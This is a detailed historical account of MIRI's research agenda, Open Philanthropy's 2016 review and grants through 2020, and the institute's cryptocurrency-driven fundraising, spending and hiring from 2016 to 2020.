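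Outside opinions were harder to find. Soares's colleagues said that Scott Aaronson, a prominent theoretical computer scientist, thought the paper important and theoretically interesting. A sceptical commenter on MIRI's fundraising post that October noted that the people blogging about the result were former staff or already close to the institute. He thought academic endorsements, collaborations and industry interest still gave little evidence that MIRI's research was good. The paper was then a month old and MIRI was still submitting it to journals, so the lack of independent assessment was weak evidence about its quality.

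The result also helped with the Löbian obstacle, a reasoner's difficulty in trusting a successor that reasons the same way. MIRI had seen no major advance on this problem since late 2012 and had planned to work on it less in 2016. A logical inductor learns to hold accurate beliefs about its own probabilities, and it expects its later beliefs to be better than its present ones. Unlike the 2013 work on probabilistic logic, logical induction came with an algorithm, though an extremely slow one. MIRI used logical induction to solve several outstanding problems about tiling agents.

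*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) gave a shorter account of the criterion the next year. By then MIRI was using logical inductors in decision theory where it had previously relied on proofs (*2017 Updates and Strategy*, 2017). Kosoy built on the method to predict sequences of observations unrelated to logic, according to MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018). Other new results concerned how logical inductors perform when they have access to one another's prices. These extensions were useful, but none was on the scale of the original paper, and MIRI had not expected one to be.

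### Conference papers and other theory

In 2015 MIRI set a goal of publishing a few strong papers in leading venues, and its two papers at UAI in 2016 were the main result. One, by Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, solved an old puzzle in game theory. Players who learn about their opponents from experience must start by assigning a nonzero probability to what those opponents will really do. This is difficult when the opponents are equally complicated and are also trying to predict the players. The paper used "reflective oracles", idealised devices that MIRI's researchers had developed to let agents reason about equally powerful agents without paradox.

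The other paper, *Safely Interruptible Agents*, is about keeping a learning system from resisting human interruption. Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind wrote it with Armstrong, one of MIRI's associates, and MIRI paid for only part of the work. Bourgon considered UAI more prestigious than most places where MIRI had published, and judged progress towards the goal "moderate (but not great)".

Two other results continued the work of 2013. LaVictoire's programs had cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma by proving things about each other's code, and Critch showed that programs with limited computing resources can do so too. Fallenstein and Kumar used HOL, a program for checking mathematical proofs, to specify an endless chain of reasoning systems in which each trusts the next. The trust holds only if no system can put off a task forever by passing it on. Because they checked the proof by machine,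 it was one of MIRI's more concrete answers to the Löbian obstacle.

MIRI also supported the wider field. In 2015 it opened an online forum for technical work, where its researchers and collaborators made 139 posts in the first year. In 2016 it ran a colloquium series with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, with 18 talks and more than 50 visiting researchers. The series replaced an earlier plan to pay a handful of professors to spend the summer at MIRI.

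### The machine-learning agenda

In 2016, Taylor, LaVictoire and Critch, three of the four researchers hired in 2015, wrote a second research programme, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (AAMLS). Unlike agent foundations, it is based on the assumption that highly capable AI will resemble present-day machine learning, in which a system learns its behaviour from data and feedback. Its aim is to find ways for people to direct such a system safely. Its two main subjects are value specification (giving a system the right goals) and error tolerance (limiting the damage when its goals or design are wrong).

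Taylor led the programme, and MIRI planned to give it about half of its research time. She answered the objection that industry would do this work anyway by arguing that the particular problems on the list were neglected. She thought they would matter most if advanced AI arrived soon, leaving little time for any research. MIRI hired Carey to support her and held three workshops on the agenda in 2016.

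Progress in 2016 fell short of the plan. The results were mostly small, such as an analysis of how errors might spread through a group of people consulting one another and a critique of one proposal for making an AI system indifferent to being switched off. MIRI attributed the shortfall partly to how preliminary the work was and partly to spending less time on research in the second half of the year than it had intended.

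MIRI's researchers spent much of the first half of 2016 on write-ups and on coordinating with other groups, and the writing continued into the autumn. The logical induction paper ran to more than 120 pages with its proofs. When a participant in the October session asked about the year's biggest mistake, Soares answered that MIRI had probably spent too much time writing up results and proposals. He thought that the paper and the new agenda were both important to get right, but that MIRI could have written less and written it faster. MIRI also listed this among its main errors of 2016 in its annual review, and planned to spend less time on papers in 2017.

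That autumn, MIRI described technical writing as one of its main bottlenecks and gave priority to recruits who could write well and quickly. Cutting back on papers made it harder for MIRI to win over academics and funders, who had little else to judge it by.

Despite the additional research time, MIRI reduced its work on AAMLS during 2017 because it had found the problems "less obviously tractable" than its other research, though it still considered them highly important. The researchers working on the agenda left on good terms for other projects, and their departure caused the largest gap between MIRI's 2017 budget and its actual spending.

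## Open Philanthropy's 2016 review and its grants to 2020

Open Philanthropy made its first general grant to MIRI, of $500,000, in August 2016, after a detailed review of MIRI's research. Open Philanthropy was then a joint project of staff at GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, had published a critique of MIRI in 2012, and MIRI (2016) listed three more public exchanges with him in 2013 and 2014.

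Open Philanthropy still found MIRI's work unusually hard to assess. MIRI was not part of mainstream academia, and the research problems it worked on often fell outside any established subfield, so few people had the background to judge its results.

### How the review worked

Two Open Philanthropy program officers did most of the work on the review. Nick Beckstead led the investigation, and Daniel Dewey concentrated on MIRI's research agenda. MIRI sent them five results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. All five were in agent foundations, four on logical uncertainty and one on how a system can reason reliably about systems like itself.

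Open Philanthropy limited MIRI's choice by asking for work by newer staff, because it wanted to know what an additional researcher would contribute. It also wanted to avoid older work that Christiano, by then one of its technical advisors, might have done with MIRI. Soares had also listed the game theory paper by Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, which he expected outsiders to like best, but the review left it out.

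Open Philanthropy's four technical advisors were Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them reviewed each of the four written papers. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from eight outsiders, seven computer science professors and one graduate student, but it lists only seven outside reviews across the papers. The outside reviewers assessed how new, difficult and significant the results were as computer science. The advisors also considered whether the work would help make advanced AI safe.

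Dewey separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda, including many conversations with MIRI's staff. Some of that time went on misunderstandings, for which Soares took the blame. Finally, Beckstead, Dewey, Karnofsky and the advisors met for a day to compare their impressions.

The fifth result, logical induction, was the one MIRI thought most impressive. The outside reviewers did not see it, because MIRI had not yet written it up and had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential. Only Dewey and Christiano saw a presentation and wrote reviews.

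### What the reviewers found

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress on agent foundations. It also thought the agenda had little potential to reduce the risks of advanced AI compared with other research it might fund. It was less sure of the second conclusion, and some advisors thought a version of the research could be very valuable if done well. But there was a strong consensus that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

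In the best-known finding, Open Philanthropy judged the reviewed output to be about what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Its advisors thought a supervised student would do substantially more in that time. The comparison covered only the reviewed results, a small part of what MIRI had published.

The table sets the verdicts beside the chance Soares had given, before the reviews, that outside reviewers would call each paper "good".

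| Result | Outside reviews | Soares's forecast of "good" | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 1 | 10% | Technically impressive |
| *Optimal Predictors* (unfinished draft) | 2 | 25% | Very mixed |
| *Inductive Coherence* | 2 | 20% | Competent, but of doubtful use |
| *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* | 2 | 8% | Easy to derive, adds little |
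| Logical induction | 0 | – | No outside verdict |

The exception was the HOL paper, Fallenstein and Kumar's machine-checked work on systems that trust their successors. In their scheme, each system assumes that some number of extremely large sets exist, and it can trust the proofs of a successor that assumes one fewer. The designers can make the chain of successors as long as they like by starting with a high enough number.

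The outside reviewer of Fallenstein and Kumar's paper estimated that only about 20 people in the world could start such a project immediately, according to Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). But the reviewer noted that Fallenstein and Kumar had not tried the method on any real self-updating program.

Both advisors who reviewed the paper doubted that it mattered for safety. They expected future AI systems to rely on heuristics or probabilities and to have little need to prove theorems about their successors. One of them called the paper the most impressive MIRI work they knew of but rated it "less promising than usual" as safety research.

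One outside reviewer of *Inductive Coherence*, an early step towards logical induction, pointed out that its method's running time grows doubly exponentially. If the number of steps were 2 to the power 2ⁿ, for example, it would rise from about 4 billion at n = 5 to 18 billion billion at n = 6. The reviewer also suspected that nobody could work out how close an early estimate was to the final one, so anyone who had to act soon could not rely on it.

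The advisor whose review of this paper is public had a related concern that, although the method is guaranteed to behave well eventually, it may assign complete certainty to something false before then. The advisor preferred work such as double Q-learning, which corrects a popular training method's tendency to overestimate future rewards.

The harshest reviews were of *Asymptotic Convergence*, which is about predicting outcomes that arrive after longer and longer delays, such as the results of long computations. One outside reviewer found gaps in the main proof but suspected that considerable effort could repair them, and thought an expert could reproduce the results in a couple of weeks and write them up in another month or two. The other reviewer thought that any competent graduate student could derive the main results "in a day or two". Since the two specialists differed this much over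 one paper, an estimate of one to three years for a whole set of results can only be rough.

### MIRI's prediction and its reply

The forecasts in the table come from an email that Soares sent Beckstead before the reviews. *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (Soares 2016) includes them as an appendix to his point-by-point reply. Soares expected most outside reviewers to find the papers correct but to doubt that the mathematics was hard or the problem important.

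He was right about the general reaction but less accurate about individual papers. He had given the paper that did best only a 10% chance of a good verdict. He had also said he would be quite surprised if anyone found serious technical flaws. When a reviewer reported gaps in the *Asymptotic Convergence* proof, he conceded that it was "a bit lax", and Taylor published clarifications.

Open Philanthropy noted that MIRI had expected reviewers to be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. If that is correct, unenthusiastic reviews are weak evidence about the research. For example, if the chance of such a review were 85% with substantial progress and 95% without it, a funder who started at even odds would lower the probability of substantial progress only to 47%. An enthusiastic review would be three times as likely with substantial progress as without it, so it would raise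 the probability to 75%.

But the argument depends on MIRI being right that good work would fail to impress reviewers. An organisation doing weak research could make the same prediction, and the HOL paper shows that a single MIRI paper could impress a specialist.

Soares accepted many of the criticisms. He agreed that neither *Inductive Coherence* nor *Asymptotic Convergence* was compelling alone, but said MIRI was interested in combining them, and that the attempt had led to logical induction. He did not mind the running times, because MIRI was looking for a theory of ideal reasoning and existing theories of that kind cannot be computed at all. He thought double Q-learning was worthwhile too, but expected other machine-learning researchers to do such work without MIRI.

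He also showed that one reviewer had missed part of *Asymptotic Convergence*. The reviewer asked why the paper ignored a standard method that averages several forecasters and gives more weight to those with better records. The paper includes a counterexample to this method. Outcomes come in longer and longer batches, each decided by one coin toss, and the results arrive only when a batch ends. After a long batch of heads, a forecaster who always says heads has a much better record than one who gives even odds. The standard method then predicts heads with near certainty, though the next toss is still fifty-fifty. The other outside reviewer had considered this counterexample and doubted that it justified abandoning the usual measure of success.

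Soares thought most of his disagreement with the advisors came from two questions that reviews of individual papers could not settle. He thought that making a very capable AI safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons would be much harder than the advisors expected. He was also more hopeful than they were that basic research could change which kind of advanced AI people built first.

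Yudkowsky questioned whether technical difficulty was the right test. In comments written before the reviews, he predicted that the ideas that eventually made AI safe would have simple cores, which reviewers would think they could have thought of themselves. He thought a complicated proof usually meant that MIRI was still confused about the subject. This is a reasonable warning against rewarding difficulty for its own sake, but it does not give a funder another way to recognise progress.

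Some outside donors thought the review was unfair. One who first gave to MIRI late in 2016 shared some of its doubts about the agenda but objected to the graduate student comparison. He thought MIRI's output might match that of some of Oxford's most talented mathematics doctoral students, and that the review's wording implied a much lower standard. He also thought the review might have given too little credit for stating new problems precisely, which can be the hard part even when the solutions are easy. A former MIRI executive who had since joined Open Philanthropy, but had no part in the grant, reacted similarly and also donated.

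A critic of MIRI, by contrast, could hardly imagine a fairer hearing, since Dewey and Christiano had both worked with MIRI before and Dewey had put in 100 hours. The review does look fair in the effort made and the people involved. Its main weakness was that it took place just before MIRI could show anyone a written version of its best result.

The critic also suspected that the review had discouraged other donors, as MIRI's autumn fundraiser was falling short. Soares worried that donors might expect Open Philanthropy to fund MIRI without their help. Strong donations that December suggest any such effect on the year's total was small.

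### Why the grant was $500,000

Open Philanthropy had considered granting MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have closed much of MIRI's funding gap and paid for four to six more full-time researchers. Because it had doubts about the research, it instead gave about $500,000 for one year, roughly a quarter of MIRI's annual budget of about $2 million.

Open Philanthropy decided to give MIRI money mostly for reasons other than the papers. It credited MIRI with early work on value alignment, the problem of giving an AI system goals that match human values, which MIRI had written about in depth since at least 2001. It also credited MIRI with helping to start other useful projects, including CFAR. It hoped that funding MIRI would bring more researchers and more varied ideas into a small field. Part of the money compensated MIRI for the time its senior staff had spent on the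 review.

Open Philanthropy was also unsure of its own assessment. Christiano, who had thought about these problems for longer than the other advisors, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. He may have understood it better, but he had also been closer to MIRI.

Open Philanthropy had other reasons not to make a larger grant. It thought MIRI's undiplomatic communication had made some mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem. It was also concerned that almost nobody on MIRI's research staff had practical experience of machine learning. It thought any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year was defensible, and chose the one it felt best signalled its attitude to MIRI. The amount was similar to what Open Philanthropy expected to give its stronger academic grantees, though it did not consider MIRI's research alone as valuable as theirs.

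Open Philanthropy said there was a strong chance it would renew the grant in 2017 and that it would probably reassess MIRI in more depth after two years. To keep funding MIRI after that, it would probably need a clearer case for agent foundations, impressive results from the new machine-learning agenda, or some other new benefit.

### What changed by October 2017

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy renewed its support with a grant to MIRI of $3.75 million over three years, which was larger and came sooner than it had expected. The grant was for general support, so MIRI could spend it as it chose. It came to $1.25 million a year, compared with the $1.5 million a year that Open Philanthropy had rejected in 2016.

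Open Philanthropy gave two main reasons. First, a machine-learning researcher had written a very positive review of logical induction. Open Philanthropy did not name the researcher, but said that they were interested in AI safety and that the field generally regarded them as outstanding, as did at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisors. It had not previously found anyone with comparable credentials who was so enthusiastic about MIRI's technical research. Second, it had made several more grants in AI safety, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a special endorsement.

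The review was good evidence, because enthusiasm from such a person was rare. But it was one opinion about one result, and one enthusiastic opinion is weaker evidence when a funder has already asked many people. Open Philanthropy remained sceptical overall because of most of its advisors' opinions and arguments, but it now saw a stronger case that the research had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable".

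Open Philanthropy said it aimed to cover about half of MIRI's annual budget, but MIRI grew too fast for a fixed amount to do that for long. $1.25 million was 59% of MIRI's spending in 2017 but only 34% in 2018.

### The committee and the later grants

In addition to its general grants, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $150,000 in 2018 for a project to retrain programmers and other technically skilled people for work on AI risk. According to Open Philanthropy, MIRI planned to pay them stipends and guide them through career changes of three to six months.

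Open Philanthropy gave another $100,000 over two years through MIRI to AI Impacts, the forecasting project MIRI housed. It described the grant as a renewal of its December 2016 support. The totals below exclude the grant because it was for AI Impacts' own work.

In February 2019 Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI more general support, on top of the 2017 grant. It increased the award that November to a total of $2,652,500 over two years. In 2020 it made its largest grant to MIRI, $7,703,750 over two years. Good Ventures dates that award to February, and MIRI announced it in April.

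By then Open Philanthropy had changed how it chose the amounts. Its committee for effective altruism support set the size of both awards by combining its members' judgements. It made some sense for this committee to handle the grants, since Open Philanthropy had described MIRI in 2016 as part of the effective altruism community and outside mainstream academia. MIRI's standing in that community had also been part of the case for funding it from the start.

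The change left outsiders with less information. In explaining its 2019 and 2020 awards, Open Philanthropy said it saw the basic pros and cons much as it had in earlier write-ups. Neither explanation mentions a new technical review or the deeper reassessment it had planned in 2016. The 2020 grant was worth $3.85 million a year, nearly eight times the 2016 grant, but the published reasons for supporting MIRI had barely changed since 2017.

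The committee may have seen unpublished evidence, especially since MIRI was by then keeping much of its research private. But the size of the later grants alone is weak evidence that the research had improved.

### Whether Ben Delo paid part of the 2020 grant

When MIRI (2020) announced the largest grant, it said $1.46 million of it came through a partnership between Open Philanthropy and Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. In *Co-funding Partnership with Ben Delo*, Karnofsky (2019) had said that Delo would initially provide around $5 million a year for Open Philanthropy to distribute.

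Delo never paid his planned share. Open Philanthropy dropped the plan after he faced legal charges, according to an update to Karnofsky's post, and Moskovitz and Tuna paid in full for the grants he was supposed to help fund. MIRI still received the full amount. Good Ventures lists the grant at $6,243,750, which leaves out Delo's planned share, so that figure understates the award.

### When the money arrived

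Open Philanthropy's general and retraining grants to MIRI from 2016 to 2020 came to $14.76 million. MIRI received the 2017 grant in instalments of $1.25 million. The last instalment had probably arrived by the end of 2019, since MIRI did not include one in its total of what Open Philanthropy would pay it in 2020 and 2021.

It did include about $1.06 million, which it called the second half of the 2019 grant. That is less than half of the $2,652,500 total, so it was probably half of the original award. If so, Open Philanthropy first awarded about $2.12 million and then added about $0.53 million in November.

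The table shows estimated payments in millions of dollars, assuming that MIRI received the addition in 2019 and the 2020 grant in two equal parts.

| Grant | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 general support | 0.50 | | | | | |
| 2017 general support | | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | | |
| 2018 retraining | | | 0.15 | | | |
| 2019 general support | | | | 1.59 | 1.06 | |
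| 2020 general support | | | | | 3.85 | 3.85 |
| Total | 0.50 | 1.25 | 1.40 | 2.84 | 4.91 | 3.85 |

MIRI expected the payments in the last two columns to cover roughly 60% of its budgets for 2020 and 2021. They came to $8.76 million, about 60% of the $14.53 million MIRI spent over the two years.

MIRI's accounts for 2020 cannot include the whole of that year's grant, because the grant was larger than all the contributions MIRI reported for the year. In April, MIRI also announced $300,000 from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that supports research on risks to humanity's survival, and $100,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaking fund within effective altruism. The grant and these two gifts add up to $8.10 million before counting any individual donor, which is more than MIRI's total revenue of $7.84 million.

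MIRI must therefore have counted some of the grant in another year, most likely 2021, because the award was made in 2020 and covered both years. Accrual accounting normally counts an unconditional grant in full in the year it is promised, so MIRI may have treated the second payment as conditional. If it counted half of the grant in 2021, about 15% of that year's record revenue came from money Open Philanthropy had awarded in 2020.

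## 2017–2018: cryptocurrency gifts and what they paid for

MIRI raised $5,849,500 in 2017, more than two and a half times its 2016 total. About 42% of the money was cryptocurrency, and nearly all of that came from four gifts.

| Donor | Currency | Value | Month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous investor | Ether | $1.01 million | May |
| Vitalik Buterin | Ether | About $764,000 | December |
| Christian Calderon | Bitcoin | $367,575 | December |
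| Three poker players, as matching funds | Bitcoin | $295,899 | December |

Ether is the currency of Ethereum, a network that Buterin invented and co-founded. MIRI valued his gift at $764,970 in its review of the year, $1,000 more than the figure it gave at the end of its December fundraiser, presumably because one of the two contains a typing error.

MIRI would have had a record fundraising year in 2017 even without cryptocurrency, which made up 42% of the $5.85 million it raised. The remaining $3.39 million or so was about 1.5 times the $2.29 million it raised in 2016. About two thirds of that increase came from Open Philanthropy, whose payments rose from $500,000 to $1.25 million. Excluding both cryptocurrency and Open Philanthropy, MIRI raised about $2.14 million in 2017, 20% more than the $1.79 million it raised from everyone except Open Philanthropy in 2016.

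The 42% may be slightly too low. MIRI said cryptocurrency made up 66% of its December fundraiser, or about $1.65 million. Adding the May gift brings the year's cryptocurrency total to $2.66 million, or 46% of contributions. MIRI had warned that some donations begun in December would arrive in January, which might explain the difference. Even if the share was 46%, the remaining donations were still 1.4 times the 2016 total.

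### The December fundraiser and the market peak

By the start of December 2017, MIRI had raised about $3.16 million that year, more than its goal of $3 million. It then opened its annual fundraiser with targets of $625,000, $850,000 and $1.25 million (MIRI, 2017). At the lowest target, it could carry out its hiring plans for 2018 but not for 2019. The middle target would pay for both years, and the highest would let it hire about twice as fast or offer higher salaries.

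MIRI based the targets on keeping 18 months of spending in reserve, rather than the 12 it had aimed for in earlier years, because it thought a larger organisation needed a longer reserve. It also assumed that about a third of the donations it would receive by the start of 2019, apart from Open Philanthropy's, would come during the fundraiser. The middle target therefore implied about $2.55 million in such donations over 13 months.

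MIRI received almost that much in December alone, $2,504,625 from 358 donors. Buterin's gift came near the end of the month, when MIRI had already passed its highest target. About $850,000 of the total (34%) was not in cryptocurrency, and that was enough to reach the middle target. Those donations alone would therefore have covered the growth MIRI had planned, and the cryptocurrency let it go beyond that plan.

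Some of those ordinary donations may have depended on cryptocurrency, though. The poker players Dan Smith, Tom Crowley and Martin Crowley had offered to match gifts to MIRI and nine other organisations, and donors reached MIRI's $300,000 limit within two weeks. The match gave some donors a reason to give that month, or to choose MIRI over a charity outside the scheme.

The fundraiser coincided with a boom in cryptocurrency prices. *Bitcoin Charity Donations Soared 10-Fold Last Year, Fidelity Says* (Roberts, 2018) reported that bitcoin rose from $1,000 in January 2017 to nearly $20,000 towards the end of the year. Donors gave nearly $70 million in digital currencies that year through Fidelity Charitable, a US organisation that passes donations on to other charities, up from $7 million the year before. Because charities in general received so much more cryptocurrency, MIRI's windfall is weak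 evidence that donors had become more impressed by its research. MIRI later called 2017 an outlier and attributed it to the December market high.

US tax rules added to the incentive. Someone who had bought coins for $50,000 and sold them for $1 million would owe tax on the $950,000 profit, which at an assumed rate of 20% would be $190,000, leaving $810,000 to give away. A donor who gave the coins directly could avoid that tax, and the charity would receive the full $1 million.

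The anonymous investor made the largest gift in May, seven months before the December peak, and MIRI counted it as international support, so neither the peak nor US tax explains the gift well.

### A second ether donor and smaller grants

In 2018 MIRI raised just over $5.1 million, 12% less than in 2017. Cryptocurrency fell to 23% of the total, or about $1.2 million, and most of that was probably one gift. In a September update MIRI (2018) announced $1.02 million from "Anonymous Ethereum Investor #2", who lived in Canada, its largest donation from an individual up to then. The donor gave through Rethink Charity Forward, which had recently set up a fund offering tax relief to MIRI's Canadian supporters. MIRI had been trying to arrange such relief for donors outside the United States since late 2016.

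One of the two anonymous investors gave again in 2021, but MIRI's accounts differ on which one. *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) identifies the donor as the one who gave $1.01 million in 2017. In the list of top contributors on its website, MIRI instead credits the 2018 investor with that gift and says the 2017 investor is a different person.

Outside cryptocurrency, contributions grew from about $3.4 million to $3.9 million. Two grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, totaling $529,000, were about as large as this increase. Beckstead, who had led Open Philanthropy's 2016 investigation of MIRI, was then managing the fund and about to step down. He recommended $488,994 for MIRI in *July 2018* (Beckstead, 2018), as part of a round that paid out all the money he still controlled.

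His reasons had little to do with new research results. He thought MIRI and the other recipients were much less limited by money than before, and suggested that they use the grants to save staff time, for example by subsidising childcare or better electronics, to raise salaries, or for some other purpose. He set the amounts roughly by staff numbers, with something extra for MIRI because donors had shown more interest in the Long-Term Future Fund than in the other fund he managed. An anonymous member of the effective altruism community complained that his explanation was perfunctory for grants of this size.

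The second grant was only $40,000 but more directly about research. According to EA Funds' *November 2018* (2018), the fund's managers considered MIRI's new research directions one promising approach to alignment.

In 2018, MIRI aimed to raise enough during the year to cover its spending in 2019 (MIRI 2018). It had received about $4.3 million by 25 November and expected to spend about $4.8 million the next year, so it set a fundraiser target of $500,000. A second target of $1.2 million would cover spending of $5.5 million, the top of its estimated range. The fundraiser brought in $946,981 from 345 donors, passing the first target but not the second.

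Matching schemes were again important. Poker players ran another match, Facebook held one on its annual giving day, and MIRI won a share of an Ethereum matching campaign run by WeTrust Spring. In 2018, 637 people and organisations gave to MIRI, compared with 745 in 2017. New donors fell by 27%, while returning donors continued to increase, as one would expect if the cryptocurrency boom had brought in people who might not otherwise have given.

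### Where the extra $950,000 went

MIRI had planned to spend about $2.8 million in 2018 and, by its own count, spent just over $3.75 million. Its review of the year gives amounts for some of the extra spending. The last item below is the remainder.

| Extra spending in 2018 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Securing, renovating and fitting out a new office | About $300,000 |
| Research internships | About $170,000 |
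| Grants for retraining | $54,000 |
| Workshops, higher salaries, visa lawyers and other costs | About $430,000 |
| Total | About $950,000 |

The exact share of the last item that went to workshops is unclear. MIRI listed its main uses of the additional money in descending order of cost, with recruitment first, then offices, then raises for existing staff. If recruitment cost more than the $300,000 for offices, the workshops probably cost at least $75,000 and could have cost several times that.

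MIRI ran these workshops with CFAR under the name AI Risk for Computer Scientists. Each lasted four and a half days, and MIRI paid all the participants' expenses. It held the first in February 2018 and seven more that year. The organisers introduced programmers to the risks of AI and to the work of MIRI and other safety groups, and MIRI got to know people it might want to hire. Buck Shlegeris, a MIRI researcher who also worked on recruitment, admitted only those he thought were probably good enough for a technical job there.

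One participant in the 2018 workshops joined MIRI full time and four became interns. MIRI thought that about ten more had good prospects of joining within a year. Several other participants went to work for other safety organisations, so the workshops helped the wider field as well as MIRI, although some of those people might have moved into AI safety anyway.

MIRI spent an average of about $19,000 on each of the nine interns, or roughly $7,600 a month. It paid more than it previously had because engineers could earn good money elsewhere. It wanted to hire three of the nine and had made formal offers to two by the time of its review.

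The office MIRI preferred was expensive partly because the landlord wanted a tenant from 1 November 2018, but MIRI could not move in until early January. MIRI also paid to divide the very open space so that researchers would have fewer distractions. It said that without the extra money it would almost certainly have ended up somewhere much worse.

Some employees had asked for low salaries when MIRI had less money, and MIRI now raised their pay closer to market rates. It also became more willing to pay the salaries needed to hire experienced engineers. MIRI made two of the retraining grants that Open Philanthropy had funded. One recipient, Carroll Wainwright, became a research scientist at the Partnership on AI, another nonprofit.

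MIRI said the "bonus" support of 2017 had allowed it to broaden its recruitment. It could have paid its 2018 bills without that money, because its revenue that year exceeded its spending by about $2 million. The 2017 gifts mattered mainly because a larger reserve made it safer to take on commitments, such as new staff or a lease, before knowing how the next fundraiser would go. By late 2018, MIRI's spending had reached the level it had planned for 2019.

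### How much MIRI saved

MIRI saved about half of what it took in over the two years. Its revenue was $11.65 million and its expenses were $5.78 million, according to its tax filings. Its net assets nearly tripled, to $8.91 million.

MIRI did most of its saving in 2017, when it spent only $2.12 million. Its surplus that year was about $3.8 million, more than all the cryptocurrency it received, so it would have saved money even without those gifts.

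MIRI's net assets grew during 2018, but they covered fewer months of its rising costs. At the end of 2017 they equalled about 25 months of spending at the 2018 rate. A year later they equalled less than 18 months at the 2019 rate, which was close to the reserve MIRI had said it wanted.

MIRI also told donors in December 2017 that it had more money than usual. It suggested that this might be a better year than most for its longer-standing supporters to fund other projects, though it knew of no better use for an additional dollar than its own work.

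### Why engineers were easier to hire

MIRI had planned to grow slowly to between 13 and 17 research staff and then stop. In late 2017 it dropped that limit and set a goal of hiring around ten new research staff over the next two years, mostly software engineers. It now believed it could make good use of as many capable researchers and engineers as it could find.

The reason was a change in the research. According to MIRI's *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, the institute had previously known how to speed up its work only by adding a "relatively atypical" kind of mathematician. Much of the difficulty in agent foundations is deciding which questions to ask, so a new researcher has to work independently and share the existing team's "research taste", its sense of which questions are worth pursuing. Few people have both the mathematical ability and that judgement, and MIRI found it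 hard to identify them without working alongside them for a while.

The new projects, most of which MIRI kept private, involved writing software to test its researchers' ideas. An engineer could build part of an experiment that somebody else had thought of. The work also gave clearer feedback, because code either passes its automatic checks or fails them. MIRI thought it understood the new area well enough to accept people whose research taste differed somewhat from its own. Applicants needed neither a doctorate nor experience in research or machine learning, but they had to be about as capable as a very good Google programmer.

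This explanation is plausible, since there are far more strong programmers than people able to do original work in mathematical logic. But individual candidates were still hard to recruit. Good engineers had well-paid alternatives, so MIRI had to raise intern wages, and anyone who wanted to work on the main new projects had to live in Berkeley. MIRI acknowledged that keeping results private would make it harder to attract and assess researchers, because outsiders would see less of the work and fewer could try collaborating on it.

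MIRI expected to make most of its hires in other areas, but it continued to recruit for agent foundations at a slower pace, mostly from people it already knew through online forums, local groups and its summer programme with CFAR. Applications to that programme rose from 50 for 20 places in 2017 to more than 170 for 30 places in 2018, so interest in this mathematical work was growing too.

### Who joined and who left

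| Year | Joined the research staff | Left |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sam Eisenstat, Marcello Herreshoff, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Abram Demski, Jesse Liptrap, Nick Tarleton | Patrick LaVictoire, Jessica Taylor, Ryan Carey |
| 2018 | Buck Shlegeris, Ben Weinstein-Raun, James Payor, Edward Kmett | – |

The first four people to join MIRI in 2017 were mathematical researchers it already knew. MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) announced their arrival and the departures of LaVictoire and Taylor. Carey left later that year to work on AI safety with Owain Evans of the Future of Humanity Institute, according to another MIRI newsletter. All three who left had worked on the 2016 machine-learning agenda.

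Liptrap and Tarleton were the first engineers MIRI hired for the new research. Liptrap had a doctorate in mathematics and had spent four years at Google. Tarleton had been lead architect at a search startup and had attended MIRI's first summer fellows programme. Weinstein-Raun, who came from the self-driving car company Cruise, was the hire from the 2018 workshops. Kmett, the most senior recruit of the period, was a well-known developer in Haskell, the programming language MIRI used for much of its new code.

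Borgeson, one of the largest donors of 2016, joined MIRI's board and helped with technical recruitment. MIRI also reorganised its operations staff in 2018, hired a new office manager and gave its main fundraiser, Colm Ó Riain, a central role in recruiting.

MIRI's review of 2018 lists only Weinstein-Raun, Payor and Kmett as new research staff that year. It omits Shlegeris, although MIRI had announced him as a new hire alongside Weinstein-Raun in September. MIRI reported in its review of 2017 that it had hired an engineer after a trial that summer, and this may have been Shlegeris. MIRI counted three towards the goal of ten, and predicted in its 2018 review that it would most likely reach six to eight by the end of 2019.

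In December 2019, MIRI (2019) reported that it had added eight people to its research team and that a ninth would start in February 2020, bringing the team to 20. These figures imply that the team had 11 members when MIRI set the goal at the end of 2017. The team had seven members in early 2017, and the arrivals and departures in the table would bring it to only ten, so the later count probably includes someone the earlier one left out.

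MIRI therefore came close to its goal, but according to its tax filings it spent 73% more in 2018 than in 2017, while its research staff grew by only about 27%, from 11 to 14. Some of the extra spending went on one-time costs such as the office, and some on recruitment that could take a year or more to produce results. Five of the eight new researchers also joined after MIRI had counted the first three.

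## 2019–2020: peak spending and research kept private

MIRI wanted its new engineers mainly for research projects that it described publicly only in outline. The projects grew out of separate ideas by Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares, and Fallenstein had begun a forerunner of the work around 2015. When MIRI announced the projects in November 2018, *2018 Update* (Soares 2018) named three themes and said MIRI would not release the technical details any time soon.

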